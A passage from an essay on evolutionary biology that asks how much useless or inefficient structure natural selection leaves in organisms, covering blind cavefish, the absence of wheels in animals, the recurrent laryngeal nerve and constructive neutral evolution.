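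The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a part using 1 per cent of a cell's energy lowers its fitness by 1 per cent. Schavemaker and Lynch describe an experiment that tried to test this in *E. coli*. The bacteria had to make the proteins for digesting the sugar lactose although there was no lactose to digest. Their growth slowed by more than the assumption predicts. Schavemaker and Lynch suggest that the useless proteins may also have interfered with other processes in the cell, in which case counting only energy underestimates how much a useless part lowers fitness.

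In animals, the mapping from energy use to fitness could be off in either direction. If an animal has plenty to eat for most of the year, a slightly larger brain may not reduce its fitness until food runs short. If the extra energy mattered only during a hungry quarter of the year, s would be about a quarter as large, and the bound would rise from 1/8,000 to 1/2,000. But an animal that uses a tenth of its energy on its young could give them a tenth more by saving 1 per cent of its total energy and putting all of it into them. In that case, using 1 per cent more energy elsewhere would reduce fitness by more than 1 per cent.

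The population size is uncertain too. Most structures in the human brain are much older than our species, and many of our ancestors probably had larger effective populations. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) gives a typical N_e of about 100,000 for multicellular species. Selection against useless tissue would have been stronger in populations of that size, though those ancestors' brains probably took a smaller share of the body's energy.

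A structure can also exceed the bound and survive, because selection can only act on variants that occur. Genes that shape one part of the brain often shape others, so a mutation that removes useless tissue may also damage something useful. If no mutation shrinks the useless part without that damage, the part will stay.

The bound also applies to each change separately. A thousand useless structures that each took slightly less than 1/8,000 of the brain's energy would together take nearly an eighth of it, and selection would do little to prevent any one of them. Whether brains contain such scattered waste is unknown, but it would accumulate in the same way that Lynch and colleagues propose for growth rates.

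Most importantly, the calculation concerns tissue that is useless for fitness, not for intelligence. The hypothalamus, which regulates body temperature, hunger and thirst, weighs about four grams, more than 20 times the bound, but selection would keep it even if it contributed nothing to thinking. A tight limit on waste in the brain would therefore weaken step 3 of the argument as applied to the brain, but large parts of the brain could still be irrelevant to intelligence.

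### Cave fish that lost their eyes

An eye is useless in a completely dark cave, and its nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, so cave animals offer a test of this reasoning. Hundreds and probably thousands of lineages, including flatworms, salamanders and fish, have lost their eyes and pigment underground. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) reviews the long dispute over why. Most of the evidence comes from the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves. Biologists can cross the two in the laboratory.

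Vision can use a large share of this fish's energy. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015), Moran, Softley and Warrant measured the energy use of its nervous tissue. They calculated that the eyes and the optic tectum, the brain's main visual area, use 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish with eyes. The share is 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, because eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. The human brain's share of the body's energy is also close to 15 per cent, according to BrainFacts' *How the blind cavefish lost its sight* (2021).

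Selection could act on a saving that large even in a tiny population. In Pachón cave, which has the best-studied blind population, N_e may be only about 200. Suppose each copy of a mutation saved 2.5 per cent, so that a fish with two copies saved the full 5 per cent. If energy maps directly onto fitness, x is 20. A mutation that raises fitness is x/(1 − e⁻ˣ) times as likely as a neutral one to spread through the whole population, so this one would be 20 times as likely. But many genes contribute to eye loss. If ten genes each gave a tenth of the saving, x would be 2 for each, and each mutation would be only a little over twice as likely to spread as a neutral one.

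### Energy saving

The energy account is the simplest explanation of eye loss, but the direct evidence for it is mixed. Charles Breder, who spent more time than almost anyone observing these fish in caves, doubted that they were short of food. Culver and colleagues reply that conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived, and that darkness makes food hard to find even when there is enough. They also note that few researchers have measured the food supply in the caves.

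Measurements of whole-animal metabolism conflict as well. One early study found that Pachón fish used 27 per cent less energy at rest than surface fish, but a later reanalysis found no difference after allowing for body fat. Another study found a difference of 50 per cent. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, suspected that these experiments had been too short, because the fish take more than a day to settle in the apparatus. They made 31 fish swim against a steady current for a week and measured their oxygen use every 20 minutes. Surface fish used more oxygen by day than by night, but cave fish did not. As a result, cave fish in the dark used 27 per cent less energy than surface fish on a normal cycle of light and dark.

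That saving comes from losing the daily rhythm, not from losing eyes. The lowest rates of oxygen use did not differ significantly between the two forms, although a fish without eyes ought to have a lower minimum. The experiment probably couldn't have detected a saving from eye loss, because a difference of 5 or 10 per cent would have been hard to detect with only six to nine fish in each group.

The reduced eyes of the Brazilian knifefish *Eigenmannia vicentespelaea* are harder to explain as a way to save energy. The fish navigates and communicates by producing a weak electric field, and it lives in a single cave system, where its eyes range from very small to completely absent. In *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes*, Fortune, Andanar and colleagues (2020) used grids of electrodes in the water to compare it with a related species in a nearby river.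 The cave fish's fields were about 50 per cent stronger on average, and producing such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. Fortune and colleagues conclude that the cave must supply enough food, so selection for saving energy probably did not drive the loss of the eyes.

This inference is weaker than it looks. An animal that is short of energy can still benefit from using it on a sense that helps it find food, and it might be able to sustain a stronger field partly because it no longer maintains eyes. The cave fish are also larger, which probably accounts for some of the difference in field strength. But the case does show that cave life doesn't simply favour the body that uses the least energy. Drift may also be especially important here, because there are only about 300 of these fish. Even if N_e were as high as 300, selection would have little effect on a saving of less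 than about 0.3 per cent, and knifefish outside caves already have rather small eyes, which presumably use little energy.

### Side effects of other genes

The eyes may instead have shrunk as a side effect of selection for something else. In Mexican cave fish embryos, a gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area than in surface fish. When researchers increase its activity in surface fish, the eyes degenerate and the fish develop more taste buds. Selection for a better sense of taste could therefore have removed the eyes even if keeping them had no disadvantage.

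Blind cave fish also tend to swim towards anything that vibrates, and in the dark, fish that do this strike at prey more often. Researchers crossed cave fish with surface fish to find stretches of DNA that influence this behaviour. Two of these stretches also influence eye size and the number of vibration sensors in the eye socket. One gene may affect all three traits, but each stretch contains many genes, and neighbouring genes with separate effects would give the same result.

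The evidence is better for pigment. Mutations in a single gene, *oca2*, make the fish albino. When researchers introduced such mutations into surface fish, the fish turned white and slept less. Variation in the DNA around *oca2* suggests that selection favoured the mutations in several caves. This may be because less sleep leaves more time for feeding, but nobody has yet shown that sleeping less helps a fish in a cave.

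Selection can also preserve a part that is no longer needed if losing it would have harmful side effects. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish*, a study of the blind loach *Triplophysa rosa*, compared how often protein-altering and silent mutations had spread. The ratio is near 1 if selection ignores a gene and near 0 if it removes almost every change. For genes that mainly affect pigment, the average was 0.55 in the cave fish, compared with 0.25 for a wider set of pigment-related genes. The ratio was lowest for pigment-related genes that also have many other functions. An animal living in the dark doesn't need its colour, but it still needs any colour gene that also does something essential.

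### Drift and broken genes

Darwin thought that cave animals lost their eyes through disuse. In modern terms, mutations that damage eyes do no harm in the dark, so selection stops removing them and they accumulate. The geneticist Horst Wilkens has defended this explanation for Mexican cavefish for about 50 years. There is good evidence that such decay happens. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, a study of a North American group, examined 88 genes involved in detecting light. At most 3 per cent of these genes were broken in surface species, and significantly more were broken in blind cave species.

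Decay takes time, however. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a broken version of a gene has spread through a whole population by generation t, if breaking the gene has no effect on fitness:

P = 1 − (4Nv + 1)·e^(−vt)

N is the effective population size and v is the rate at which mutation breaks the gene. If v is 1 in 100,000 per generation and N is 200, P is about 9 per cent after 10,000 generations. The most thorough estimate is that cave and surface fish have been separate for 161,000 to 191,000 generations, which gives a P of 80 to 85 per cent. Drift and mutation could therefore have blinded the fish in that time, unless the caves are much younger than the estimate suggests.

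The formula assumes a sealed cave, but floods wash in surface fish, and some of them breed and pass on working eye genes. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) built a model of a cave population with selection, immigration and mutation in every generation. They estimate that a gene variant that causes blindness would need a selective advantage of at least 0.5 per cent, and perhaps as much as 50 per cent, to become common despite immigration. Neutral mutation can dominate only if immigration is rarer than mutation. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a population of 200, that means fewer than one immigrant that breeds every 500 generations.

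This is the best argument that some kind of selection acted in the Mexican caves, since surface fish evidently get in. An advantage of 0.5 per cent is also well below the measured share of a fish's energy that vision uses. But in the model, the advantage could equally come from a better sense of taste or from saving energy.

Genetic mapping seemed to offer a more direct way to distinguish selection from drift, but its results are harder to interpret than they first appeared. *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, a study of cave crustaceans, describes a comparison of the cave and surface versions of many genes in the Mexican fish. The cave versions that affected eye size consistently made eyes smaller, which looked like selection. Of those that affected the number of pigment cells, some increased it and others reduced it, which looked like drift. But Culver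 and colleagues object that most mutations that damage an eye gene will make the eye smaller whether or not selection favours small eyes. The later work on *oca2* also suggests that selection acted on pigment.

Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation both contributed to the loss of eyes and pigment, and complain that most studies have tested for only one of them. Evidence that either selection or drift could have removed the eyes doesn't rule out the other. The evidence from other cave animals is also mixed. In the crustacean *Gammarus minus*, individuals with smaller eyes breed more successfully in caves, while those with larger eyes do better in springs, but nobody knows why small eyes help. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* attributes the decline of vision genes in another blind loach partly to neutral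 decay, and the greater activity of its smell genes to selection.

On any of these accounts, once an energy-intensive organ stopped being useful, evolution got rid of it but kept part of the process that builds it. A Mexican cave fish embryo still starts to make eyes, which then stop growing and break down, and skin covers what is left. Cells in the young retina keep dividing while others die, so the fish still spends energy on tissue that it then destroys. Culver and colleagues infer that losing the eyes probably saves little energy during development, though nobody has measured this directly. An engineer designing a fish for life in a cave would leave the eyes out from the start. Selection could do the same only if some mutation stopped eye development at the outset without harming the rest of the growing head.

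## Path dependence and the absence of wheels in animals

Step 2 of the argument is that evolution can only alter what already exists, through changes that can each spread through a population. If so, evolution cannot produce some useful designs. The usual example is the wheel. People have used wheels for more than 5,000 years, but no animal has them. Biologists disagree about whether evolution had no way to produce wheels or whether animals would have had little use for them.

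### Evolution as tinkering

François Jacob (1977) argued in *Evolution and Tinkering* that natural selection works more like a tinkerer than like an engineer, the usual comparison. A tinkerer makes something usable out of whatever is lying around, such as a roulette wheel out of an old bicycle wheel, whereas an engineer plans a product in advance and obtains materials and tools made for the job.

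Jacob's main example, taken from the biologist Ernst Mayr, was the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish with pouches in the oesophagus, which gradually enlarged into lungs. Air and food still share a passage in our throats, which is why people can choke.

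Jacob also applied the idea to the human brain. He described a recent cortex that controls thought but only partly controls the older structures beneath it, which govern emotion, and he compared the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart. Neuroanatomists have since largely abandoned that picture, because other vertebrates have versions of the same main divisions of the brain, and evolution altered the old parts as well as enlarging the cortex. The brain is still a product of tinkering, since the cortex grew out of tissue that earlier vertebrates already had, but the cortex is not a separate new layer that an engineer could take out on its own.

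### Fitness valleys

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described the main limit on this process by picturing a landscape in which each point is a possible form of the organism and its height is that form's fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. At the top of a hill every small change lowers fitness, so the population stays there even if a much higher hill stands nearby. The low ground between the two hills is a fitness valley, made up of intermediate forms less fit than those on either hilltop.

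*Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), gives an example from butterflies. Many bad-tasting butterflies have bright warning patterns, and birds learn to avoid a pattern by trying a few of the insects that carry it. Species that share a pattern therefore share the losses. Among the long-winged butterflies of the tropical American rainforests, the biologist John Turner counted six such patterns, which often occur in the same places. If all the species had one pattern, each would presumably lose fewer butterflies to inexperienced birds. But a butterfly halfway between two patterns resembles neither, so birds have not learned to avoid it. Two patterns can therefore coexist indefinitely if no single mutation can bridge the gap between them.

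Dawkins compares evolution under this restriction to building the first jet engine by changing a propeller engine one screw or rivet at a time. Every intermediate engine would have to fly better than the one before.

### Dawkins's list of constraints

Historical constraints of this kind are one of six reasons Dawkins gives for not expecting animals to be perfect. Another, closely related reason is a shortage of genetic variation. Cattle breeders have bred for milk, beef, size, hornlessness and fierceness, but every attempt to breed cows that have more daughters than sons has failed, apparently because the necessary variants do not exist.

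A shortage of mutations can matter without being absolute. Dawkins imagines that feathers might have been better for bats than their flaps of skin, and that bats' ancestors could eventually have produced the mutations for feathers. If mutations for skin flaps turned up sooner, the ancestors of bats would already have had passable wings by the time any feathers appeared, and going back to start again with feathers would have made them worse flyers. So a small difference in how often two kinds of mutation occur could decide the design of a whole group of animals.

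The other four constraints do not concern which designs evolution can reach:

- **Time lags.** An animal's genes spread under past conditions. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball is safer from a fox but not from a car.
- **Costs and materials.** Whatever a bird puts into flight muscle it cannot put into eggs.
- **Selection at another level.** One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease. The variant persists where malaria is common, although some children inherit the disease.
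- **Unpredictable surroundings.** A rule such as keeping off thin branches works on average, but now and then a thick branch breaks.

Limited resources and materials explain why no animal is the best at everything, but they aren't evidence of bad design if we judge efficiency by trade-offs. A time lag can leave an animal with a trait that is no longer useful, such as the eyes of the first fish in a dark cave. Time lags are therefore a better reason than path dependence to expect useless parts, at least until selection or mutation removes them.

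Gould and Lewontin went further. They thought that inheritance from ancestors and the way embryos develop could matter more than selection in determining which changes are possible. Dawkins cautioned against taking this too far. If history restricted evolution as tightly as the jet engine comparison suggests, animals should be absurd contraptions, yet a cheetah or a swift moves extremely well. Unrelated animals in Australia, South America and the Old World have also evolved very similar solutions to the same problems, some so similar that they misled experts in classification. This convergence means that evolution can reach at least some good designs from several starting points. Step 2 is true, but it does not establish how often a good design is out of reach.

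### The laryngeal nerve

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is one of the clearest cases of a design that evolution has been unable to correct. It controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box, but it reaches them by a detour down into the chest, around a large artery near the heart, and back up.

*A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) explains how the recurrent laryngeal nerve's detour arises in each embryo. The nerve forms when the embryo has almost no neck, and it passes behind the arteries next to the developing heart, close to the throat. As the neck grows, the heart descends into the chest and the arteries drag the nerve down with them. In our fish ancestors, which had no necks, the same route was more or less direct. The detour grew as necks lengthened, and Dawkins notes that each small lengthening did little harm.

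The nerve's path is about twice the length of the neck, so it approaches five metres in the tallest giraffes, whose necks reach up to 2.4 metres. The dinosaur *Supersaurus* had a neck of at least 14 metres, so its laryngeal nerve fibres were probably more than 28 metres long. No one has seen a dinosaur's nerves, but every living four-limbed vertebrate that anatomists have examined, from frogs to birds, has the same loop. Wedel calculates that the slowest pain fibres, if *Supersaurus* had them, would have taken almost a minute to carry a signal from the larynx to the brain. Giraffes partly compensate with thicker, better insulated fibres that conduct faster, a typical example of evolutionary tinkering.

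No long-necked animal has evolved a direct nerve to the larynx, apparently because the variation that selection would need does not occur without disturbing the main arteries. In fewer than 1 per cent of people, the right nerve does run directly to the larynx, because the artery to the right arm has developed abnormally and nothing pulls the nerve down. The left nerve takes the direct route in about 0.04 per cent of people, all of whom have their internal organs reversed left to right. In both conditions the nerve on the opposite side still loops round the aorta, so neither is a step towards a body with two direct nerves. Wedel concludes that the loop is about as fixed as having a heart.

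The need to supply other organs does not explain why the laryngeal nerve takes a detour through the chest to reach the larynx. Wedel has pointed out that the nerve sends large branches to the oesophagus and windpipe along the way, but the vagus nerve, from which it branches, runs down the neck in any case and could supply those organs.

### Ways across a valley

A single mutation with a large effect can sometimes cross a fitness valley. Dawkins cites the moth *Zygaena ephialtes*, which has switched from one warning pattern to another in southern Europe but keeps the old one elsewhere.

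Drift can also carry a population through a valley if the valley is shallow. Suppose a better design needs two mutations, and the first is harmful on its own. Any of 1,000 different mutations would serve as the first, and each occurs once per 100 million gene copies in each generation. If these mutations were neutral, one of them would spread through the whole population about every 100,000 generations. If each copy lowers fitness by 0.01 per cent and N_e is 10,000, a mutation spreads only 7.5 per cent as often as a neutral one, and the wait is about 1.3 million generations. If each copy lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent, a mutation practically never spreads. But drift is ten times stronger in a population with an N_e of 1,000, and there the wait for a mutation with this larger effect is also about 1.3 million generations.

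Large populations can also cross the valley another way, because the second mutation can occur while the first is still rare. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 0.1 per cent, selection removes the harmful copies as fast as mutation produces them once they make up about 1 per cent of the total. With an N_e of 10,000, that is about 200 copies out of 20,000. Suppose that one particular further mutation, also occurring once per 100 million copies, gives any of these copies a 1 per cent advantage. Chance eliminates most new mutations, even useful ones, and one with that advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. The population would then cross the valley about once in 25 million generations, or about once in 250,000 with an N_e of a million. The two mutations have to lie close together on the chromosome, since sexual reproduction would otherwise separate them, and the waits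 grow very quickly if several harmful mutations must combine before anything improves.

Dawkins concludes from Wright's work on drift that, oddly, weak selection can help a population towards a better design, because selection alone keeps it on whatever low hill it has climbed. Periods of weak selection, when the population drifts, may alternate with periods of strong selection, when it climbs.

Evolution can sometimes reach a new design without passing through less fit intermediates. Jacob describes how this can happen when a cell accidentally copies a gene. One copy keeps doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations more or less freely and occasionally gains a new function. With a single copy, the same mutations would have destroyed a working part. Most spare copies decay, but much of the variety of animal proteins probably arose this way.

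A change in the environment can remove a fitness valley. In water with plenty of oxygen, a pouch in the oesophagus would have helped a fish little and might have made it swim less well, but in a stagnant pool the pouch helped from the start.

Finally, a part can evolve through intermediate stages while doing another job. Two of the three small bones in the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw joint. They could transmit some sound while they still worked as jaw bones, so no generation of animals had a useless half-built ear. People who argue that a complex part could not have evolved gradually often overlook this, because they consider only whether half of the part would do its present job.

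### Gould and Dawkins on the wheel

Evolving wheels would seem to require a much harder crossing. Gould discussed the problem in a 1981 essay, which the University of Houston's *A Man with Wheels?* summarises. A wheel has to turn without limit, so nothing can join it permanently to the body. Blood vessels and nerves can cross a hip or shoulder because the joint always turns back, but they would twist until they tore if they crossed an axle.

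A living wheel might get its oxygen by diffusion instead, the random drifting of molecules, but this works only over tiny distances. A molecule takes on average about

t = L²/2D

to diffuse a distance L, where D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for oxygen in water. Over a thousandth of a millimetre this takes a quarter of a millisecond. Over one centimetre it takes about seven hours. Gould concluded that wheels would work well, but that large animals cannot build them because of the kind of body they have inherited.

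Dawkins has focused more on how a wheel could evolve than on how useful a finished one would be. He suggested that the wheel may be a solution any engineer can see but evolution cannot reach, because the intermediate stages would be worse than what came before. A joint loose enough to spin works badly until the rest of the wheel exists. Carroll's remark about snakes on wheels relies on the same reasoning.

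Scholtz (2008), in *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?*, thinks the argument from blood supply is too restrictive, because a wheel need not be alive. An animal could grow a ring of horn or hair around part of its body and lubricate it with a gland. Earthworms do something similar when they secrete a ring of mucus that comes away from the skin. Muscle would still be a poor motor, because it can only pull between two attached points. But it could turn a wheel through a crank, as a cyclist's legs do, or the animal could freewheel and push itself along with its tail, as Scholtz suggests.

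One animal part goes further than Scholtz's imaginary ring. Many clams and some snails have a rod in the gut called the crystalline style, made of protein and sugars. Its inner end lies in a sac lined with tiny beating hairs called cilia, which turn the rod so that it winds in strings of mucus containing food. The other end slowly dissolves in the stomach and releases digestive enzymes, while the sac adds new material. Biologists disagree about how fast the rod turns and whether it turns all the time. But it appears to rotate freely, has no blood vessels, and is replaced as it wears away, so a freely turning part is possible in an animal. Unlike an axle, though, the style doesn't carry any weight.

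This weakens Gould's version of the argument more than Dawkins's. A ring of horn is possible as a finished structure, but each stage in its evolution would still have to help the animal, and nobody has described a plausible series of such stages.

### LaBarbera's reply

The anatomist Michael LaBarbera argued instead, in *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983), that animals lack wheels mainly because wheels are rarely worth having. In the paper's opening, reprinted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (2013), he calls the question part of the "professional folklore" of biology, which every biologist knows and few discuss in print.

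Obstacles are one reason. Take a wheel of radius r that carries a load W and rests against a step of height h. A horizontal push F at the axle will lift it over the step only if

F/W > √(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

Pushing a wheel over a step three-tenths as high as its radius takes a force roughly equal to the whole load. A step half as high as the radius takes 1.7 times the load, and a wheel cannot climb a step as high as its radius, however hard one pushes. A 15-centimetre kerb is about half the radius of a wheelchair's large wheels. Science Musings (1993) mentions LaBarbera's example of such a kerb, which can be insurmountable for a wheelchair user but hardly slows a walker.

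Small wheels are much harder to push over obstacles. A cart wheel with a radius of 60 centimetres needs a push of a tenth of its load to get over a three-millimetre pebble. A wheel with a radius of one centimetre, about right for a mouse, needs a push equal to its load. Small obstacles are far more common than large ones on natural ground, so a mouse on wheels would often meet serious obstacles on a path that looks smooth to us.

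Soft ground is another problem, because a rolling wheel keeps pressing a rut into it, while a foot presses down only where it steps. Rolling resistance is five to eight times as great on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and 10 to 15 times as great on sand. Wheels also need more room to turn than legs do, and they cannot climb, dig, grasp or jump.

LaBarbera extended the argument to propellers. According to Science Musings, he gave typical efficiencies of about 60 per cent for ships' propellers and 80 per cent for aircraft propellers, and up to 96 per cent for a flexible foil that flaps like a fish's tail or a bird's wing. Efficiency here is the share of the power that becomes thrust. This comparison overstates the difference because it is between typical propellers and the best foils. The propeller of the *Gossamer Condor*, a human-powered aircraft, reached 88 per cent. Even so, there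 is no sign that fish would gain by having propellers instead of tails.

Rotation does better at very small scales. The Reynolds number compares momentum with friction in a fluid:

Re = vL/ν

where v is speed, L is length and ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for water. A one-metre fish swimming at one metre per second has a Reynolds number of about a million. For a bacterium two thousandths of a millimetre long that swims at 0.03 millimetres per second, it is about 0.00006. Friction is so dominant there that the bacterium stops almost at once when it stops swimming, and a stiff paddle that waved back and forth would get nowhere, because each return stroke would undo the stroke before. A turning corkscrew avoids this, because it never reverses.

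Many bacteria swim by spinning a flagellum. A bacterial flagellum is a long corkscrew-shaped filament, turned by a motor in the cell membrane that runs on a flow of charged particles. The cell can travel up to 60 times its own length in a second. The filament is inert protein and needs no nutrients, although Gould explained this exception to the absence of wheels by size, arguing that nutrients can diffuse across such a small gap. Archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, have a rotary swimming motor with a different structure that seems to have evolved separately.

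The bacterial motor probably did not arise all at once either. Its base resembles a device that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. Gene comparisons suggest that the injector evolved from the motor, but both contain protein-export machinery, which could have been useful before anything rotated.

Rotation is even more widespread inside cells. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, sits in a membrane and has a shaft that turns as charged particles flow through the enzyme. As the shaft turns, it changes the shape of the surrounding parts, which assemble three molecules of ATP per revolution. Nearly all organisms have this enzyme, so animals contain an enormous number of rotating parts, though they don't travel on any of them.

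LaBarbera claimed that organisms have evolved rotation wherever it is a practical way to travel. The bacteria fit this claim, as do larger organisms that roll. *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean from the Pacific coast of Panama, has legs too short to walk on land. When a wave leaves it on the beach, it somersaults backward to the water, rolling on the hard sand for nearly half of each somersault. The mother-of-pearl caterpillar rolls backward away from attackers, and a Namibian spider tucks in its legs and rolls down dunes. Carleton University notes that South American pebble toads curl into balls and tumble away from predators, and that tumbling to spread seeds evolved several times in different desert plants.

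These organisms need no axle because the whole body turns. Rolling can also evolve easily from a useful first step, which a wheel on an axle lacks. Many animals curl up for protection, and an animal that curls up on a slope will sometimes roll.

Dung beetles come closest to using wheels. They shape dung into a smooth ball and push it backwards for up to several metres, with the tips of their hind legs acting as an axis. The ball is not part of the beetle, so it needs no blood supply. Dung rolling evolved several times, and some lineages later lost the behaviour.

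Scholtz objects to explanations like LaBarbera's, and to Gould's, that some habitats are hard and fairly smooth, and a low-friction wheel might be an advantage there. This seems right, and it limits LaBarbera's argument, which accounts well for the absence of wheels in forests, on mountains and in water. On a dry lake bed, the absence may owe more to the fitness valley between animals without wheels and animals with them. But an animal that lives there usually also has to cross rougher ground, and its ancestors came from somewhere else, so wheels would be useful only in a small region. The two explanations are compatible, and I give LaBarbera's more weight for most animals.

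### Carts and camels

Human history offers a partial test, because people can use wheels without having to evolve them. The historian Richard Bulliet found that wheeled transport disappeared from the Middle East between about 200 and 500 AD and did not return to most of the region until after 1800 (Piore, 2015, *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*). Camels had replaced it because they were stronger than oxen and ate desert plants, which were free.

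The University of Houston, following Gould, adds that one boy could manage six camels, while a cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen. It dates the shift from carts to camels to the departure of the Romans, when the roads decayed. But the eastern half of the empire held Syria and Egypt until the seventh century, and Bulliet dates the shift earlier than that, so the price of camel transport probably mattered more than the loss of the roads.

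Bulliet also points out that Japan made little use of wheeled vehicles before modern times. In Mexico, people made wheeled toy animals long before Europeans arrived but did not use wheels for transport. They had the idea, but they had no oxen or horses to pull a cart.

These cases support LaBarbera in one respect. Whole societies knew about the wheel and found it not worth using, so its absence need not mean that it was unattainable. But the cases are only indirect evidence about animals. An ox cart relies on legs as well as wheels, and Bulliet compared the costs of two kinds of transport, including feed and wages, rather than the mechanics of wheels and legs. Wheels also seem more useful to us than they would be to an animal, because we build roads for them.

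### Missing designs and surplus parts

If Gould and Dawkins are right that wheels would benefit some animals, evolution missed a good design, as step 2 predicts. If LaBarbera is right, evolution missed very little, and the absence of wheels is not an example of path dependence. Either way, the absence of wheels does not support step 3, the claim that evolved systems contain inefficient or unnecessary parts, in the way people often assume, because a part that an animal lacks cannot be one of its unnecessary parts.

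The absence of wheels in animals doesn't by itself show that they have unnecessary parts. To show that, one would have to find something in an animal's existing design that it could do without. Legs use more energy than wheels on a hard road, so they are inefficient there by the standard of an engineer who is free to start afresh. But a horse needs its knees. A designer who replaced its legs with wheels could leave the knees out, but a horse with legs and no knees couldn't walk.

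The laryngeal nerve is better evidence for step 3, because it is an actual part with a defect. However, it shows only that natural selection leaves inefficient parts, not that it leaves unnecessary ones. The nerve is longer than it needs to be, but the body needs it. Cutting it on one side usually makes a person hoarse, and cutting it on both sides can obstruct breathing.

Path dependence can help preserve a useless part, such as the eyes that a cave fish embryo still begins to build, because evolving a leaner body may require passing through less fit intermediate forms. This does not establish how much waste animals have.

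Evolution may have missed good designs, which should encourage people building machines to look for designs that no animal has, as the inventors of the wheel did. But this possibility doesn't help them decide which parts of an existing animal or brain to leave out.

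## Redundant parts and parts that became indispensable by accident

A part that was useless when it arose may be necessary now. The rest of the organism keeps changing, and some of those changes may be harmless only because the part is there. The part is then entrenched, meaning that removing it would break the system, even though it added nothing at first.

### How a useless part becomes indispensable

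In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described a general way for this to happen and called it constructive neutral evolution. "Constructive" means that the system gains parts or dependencies, and "neutral" means that selection does not favour the gain. One of his examples concerns *Neurospora*, a bread mould. Some genes in its mitochondria, the cell's power plants, contain introns, which are stretches that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy before it can use it. Some of these introns fold up and cut themselves out. Others can do so only when a protein called CYT-18 binds to them, although CYT-18 also has an unrelated job in making proteins. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, retell Stoltzfus's account of how this arose:

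1. **A chance interaction.** CYT-18 happened to stick to an intron's RNA. This made no difference, because the intron cut itself out anyway.
2. **A masked mutation.** A mutation damaged the intron's ability to cut itself out. It would normally have been harmful, but CYT-18 held the RNA in a working shape, so the mutation had no effect on fitness and could spread by drift.
3. **A dependence.** From then on, any mutation that stopped CYT-18 from binding was harmful, and selection removed it.
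4. **A bias against return.** Many further mutations can damage the intron, but very few can repair it, so the dependence tends to deepen.

Relatives of CYT-18 in some other species bind to introns without helping to cut them out, which suggests that the binding came first. In the conventional explanation, a mutation broke the intron first, and CYT-18 then evolved to repair it. Supporters of Stoltzfus's account object that a harmful mutation would probably have disappeared before any repair evolved.

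Stoltzfus calls the binding at step 1 an excess capacity, meaning that the organism could lose it without losing fitness. By step 3, losing the binding would reduce fitness, even though CYT-18 itself may not have changed in between.

### The bias against return

Stoltzfus compares the fourth step to the cables behind a desk, which start out untangled. Because there is only one untangled arrangement and a vast number of tangled ones, the cables are likely to get more tangled each time someone moves the printer without looking under the desk, even though nobody wants that.

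Some single-celled organisms called ciliates have genes in a similar state. They keep an archive copy of their genome in which the pieces of a gene may be out of order or reversed, and they reassemble the pieces in a working copy. According to *Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012), a gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements, and only one is in order. Once a cell can reassemble scrambled genes, further scrambling does no harm, and most random rearrangements scramble the genes more.

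The bias can be written as a ratio. If changes of type i occur at a rate μᵢ and each has a chance πᵢ of spreading through the population, then

rate of type i / rate of type j = (μᵢ/μⱼ) · (πᵢ/πⱼ)

Stoltzfus applies this to RNA editing in trypanosomes, the group of parasites that includes the cause of sleeping sickness. Their mitochondrial genes lack letters that the cell has to insert into the RNA copy, using short guide RNAs as templates. Suppose a stretch of a gene has 30 places where a letter could be lost without harm because the editing machinery would restore it in the RNA. After one loss, one mutation would put the letter back in the gene and 29 would remove another. If all these changes are neutral, the second factor is 1 and another loss is 29 times as likely as a return.

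That ratio shrinks as losses accumulate. If losing a letter and regaining one were equally likely at each place, the process would level off with about 15 of the 30 missing. If losses were three times as common, it would level off at 22 or 23. So the process doesn't make a system ever more complicated, but it can add a lot of complexity. The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* edits more than 3,000 places, using over 1,000 guide RNAs and about 70 proteins, to make the same proteins that its ancestors made without editing.

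Selection can stop the process if the extra complication uses enough energy. Suppose each further step lowers fitness by s per gene copy, in a species with two copies of each gene. Near the drift threshold, a harmful step is e⁻ˣ times as likely to spread as its reversal, where x = 4N_e·s. A 29-to-1 bias towards further steps therefore outweighs selection as long as x is below about 3.4. If N_e is 10,000, each step can lower fitness by up to 0.008 per cent, but if N_e is a million, the limit is a hundredth of that. Entrenched complication should therefore be more common in species with small populations, as surplus DNA is.

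### A third protein in a fungal pump

The best-studied natural example is a pump that acidifies compartments inside cells. In animals, the pump's rotating ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third, Vma11, and a fungus that lacks any of the three has no working pump.

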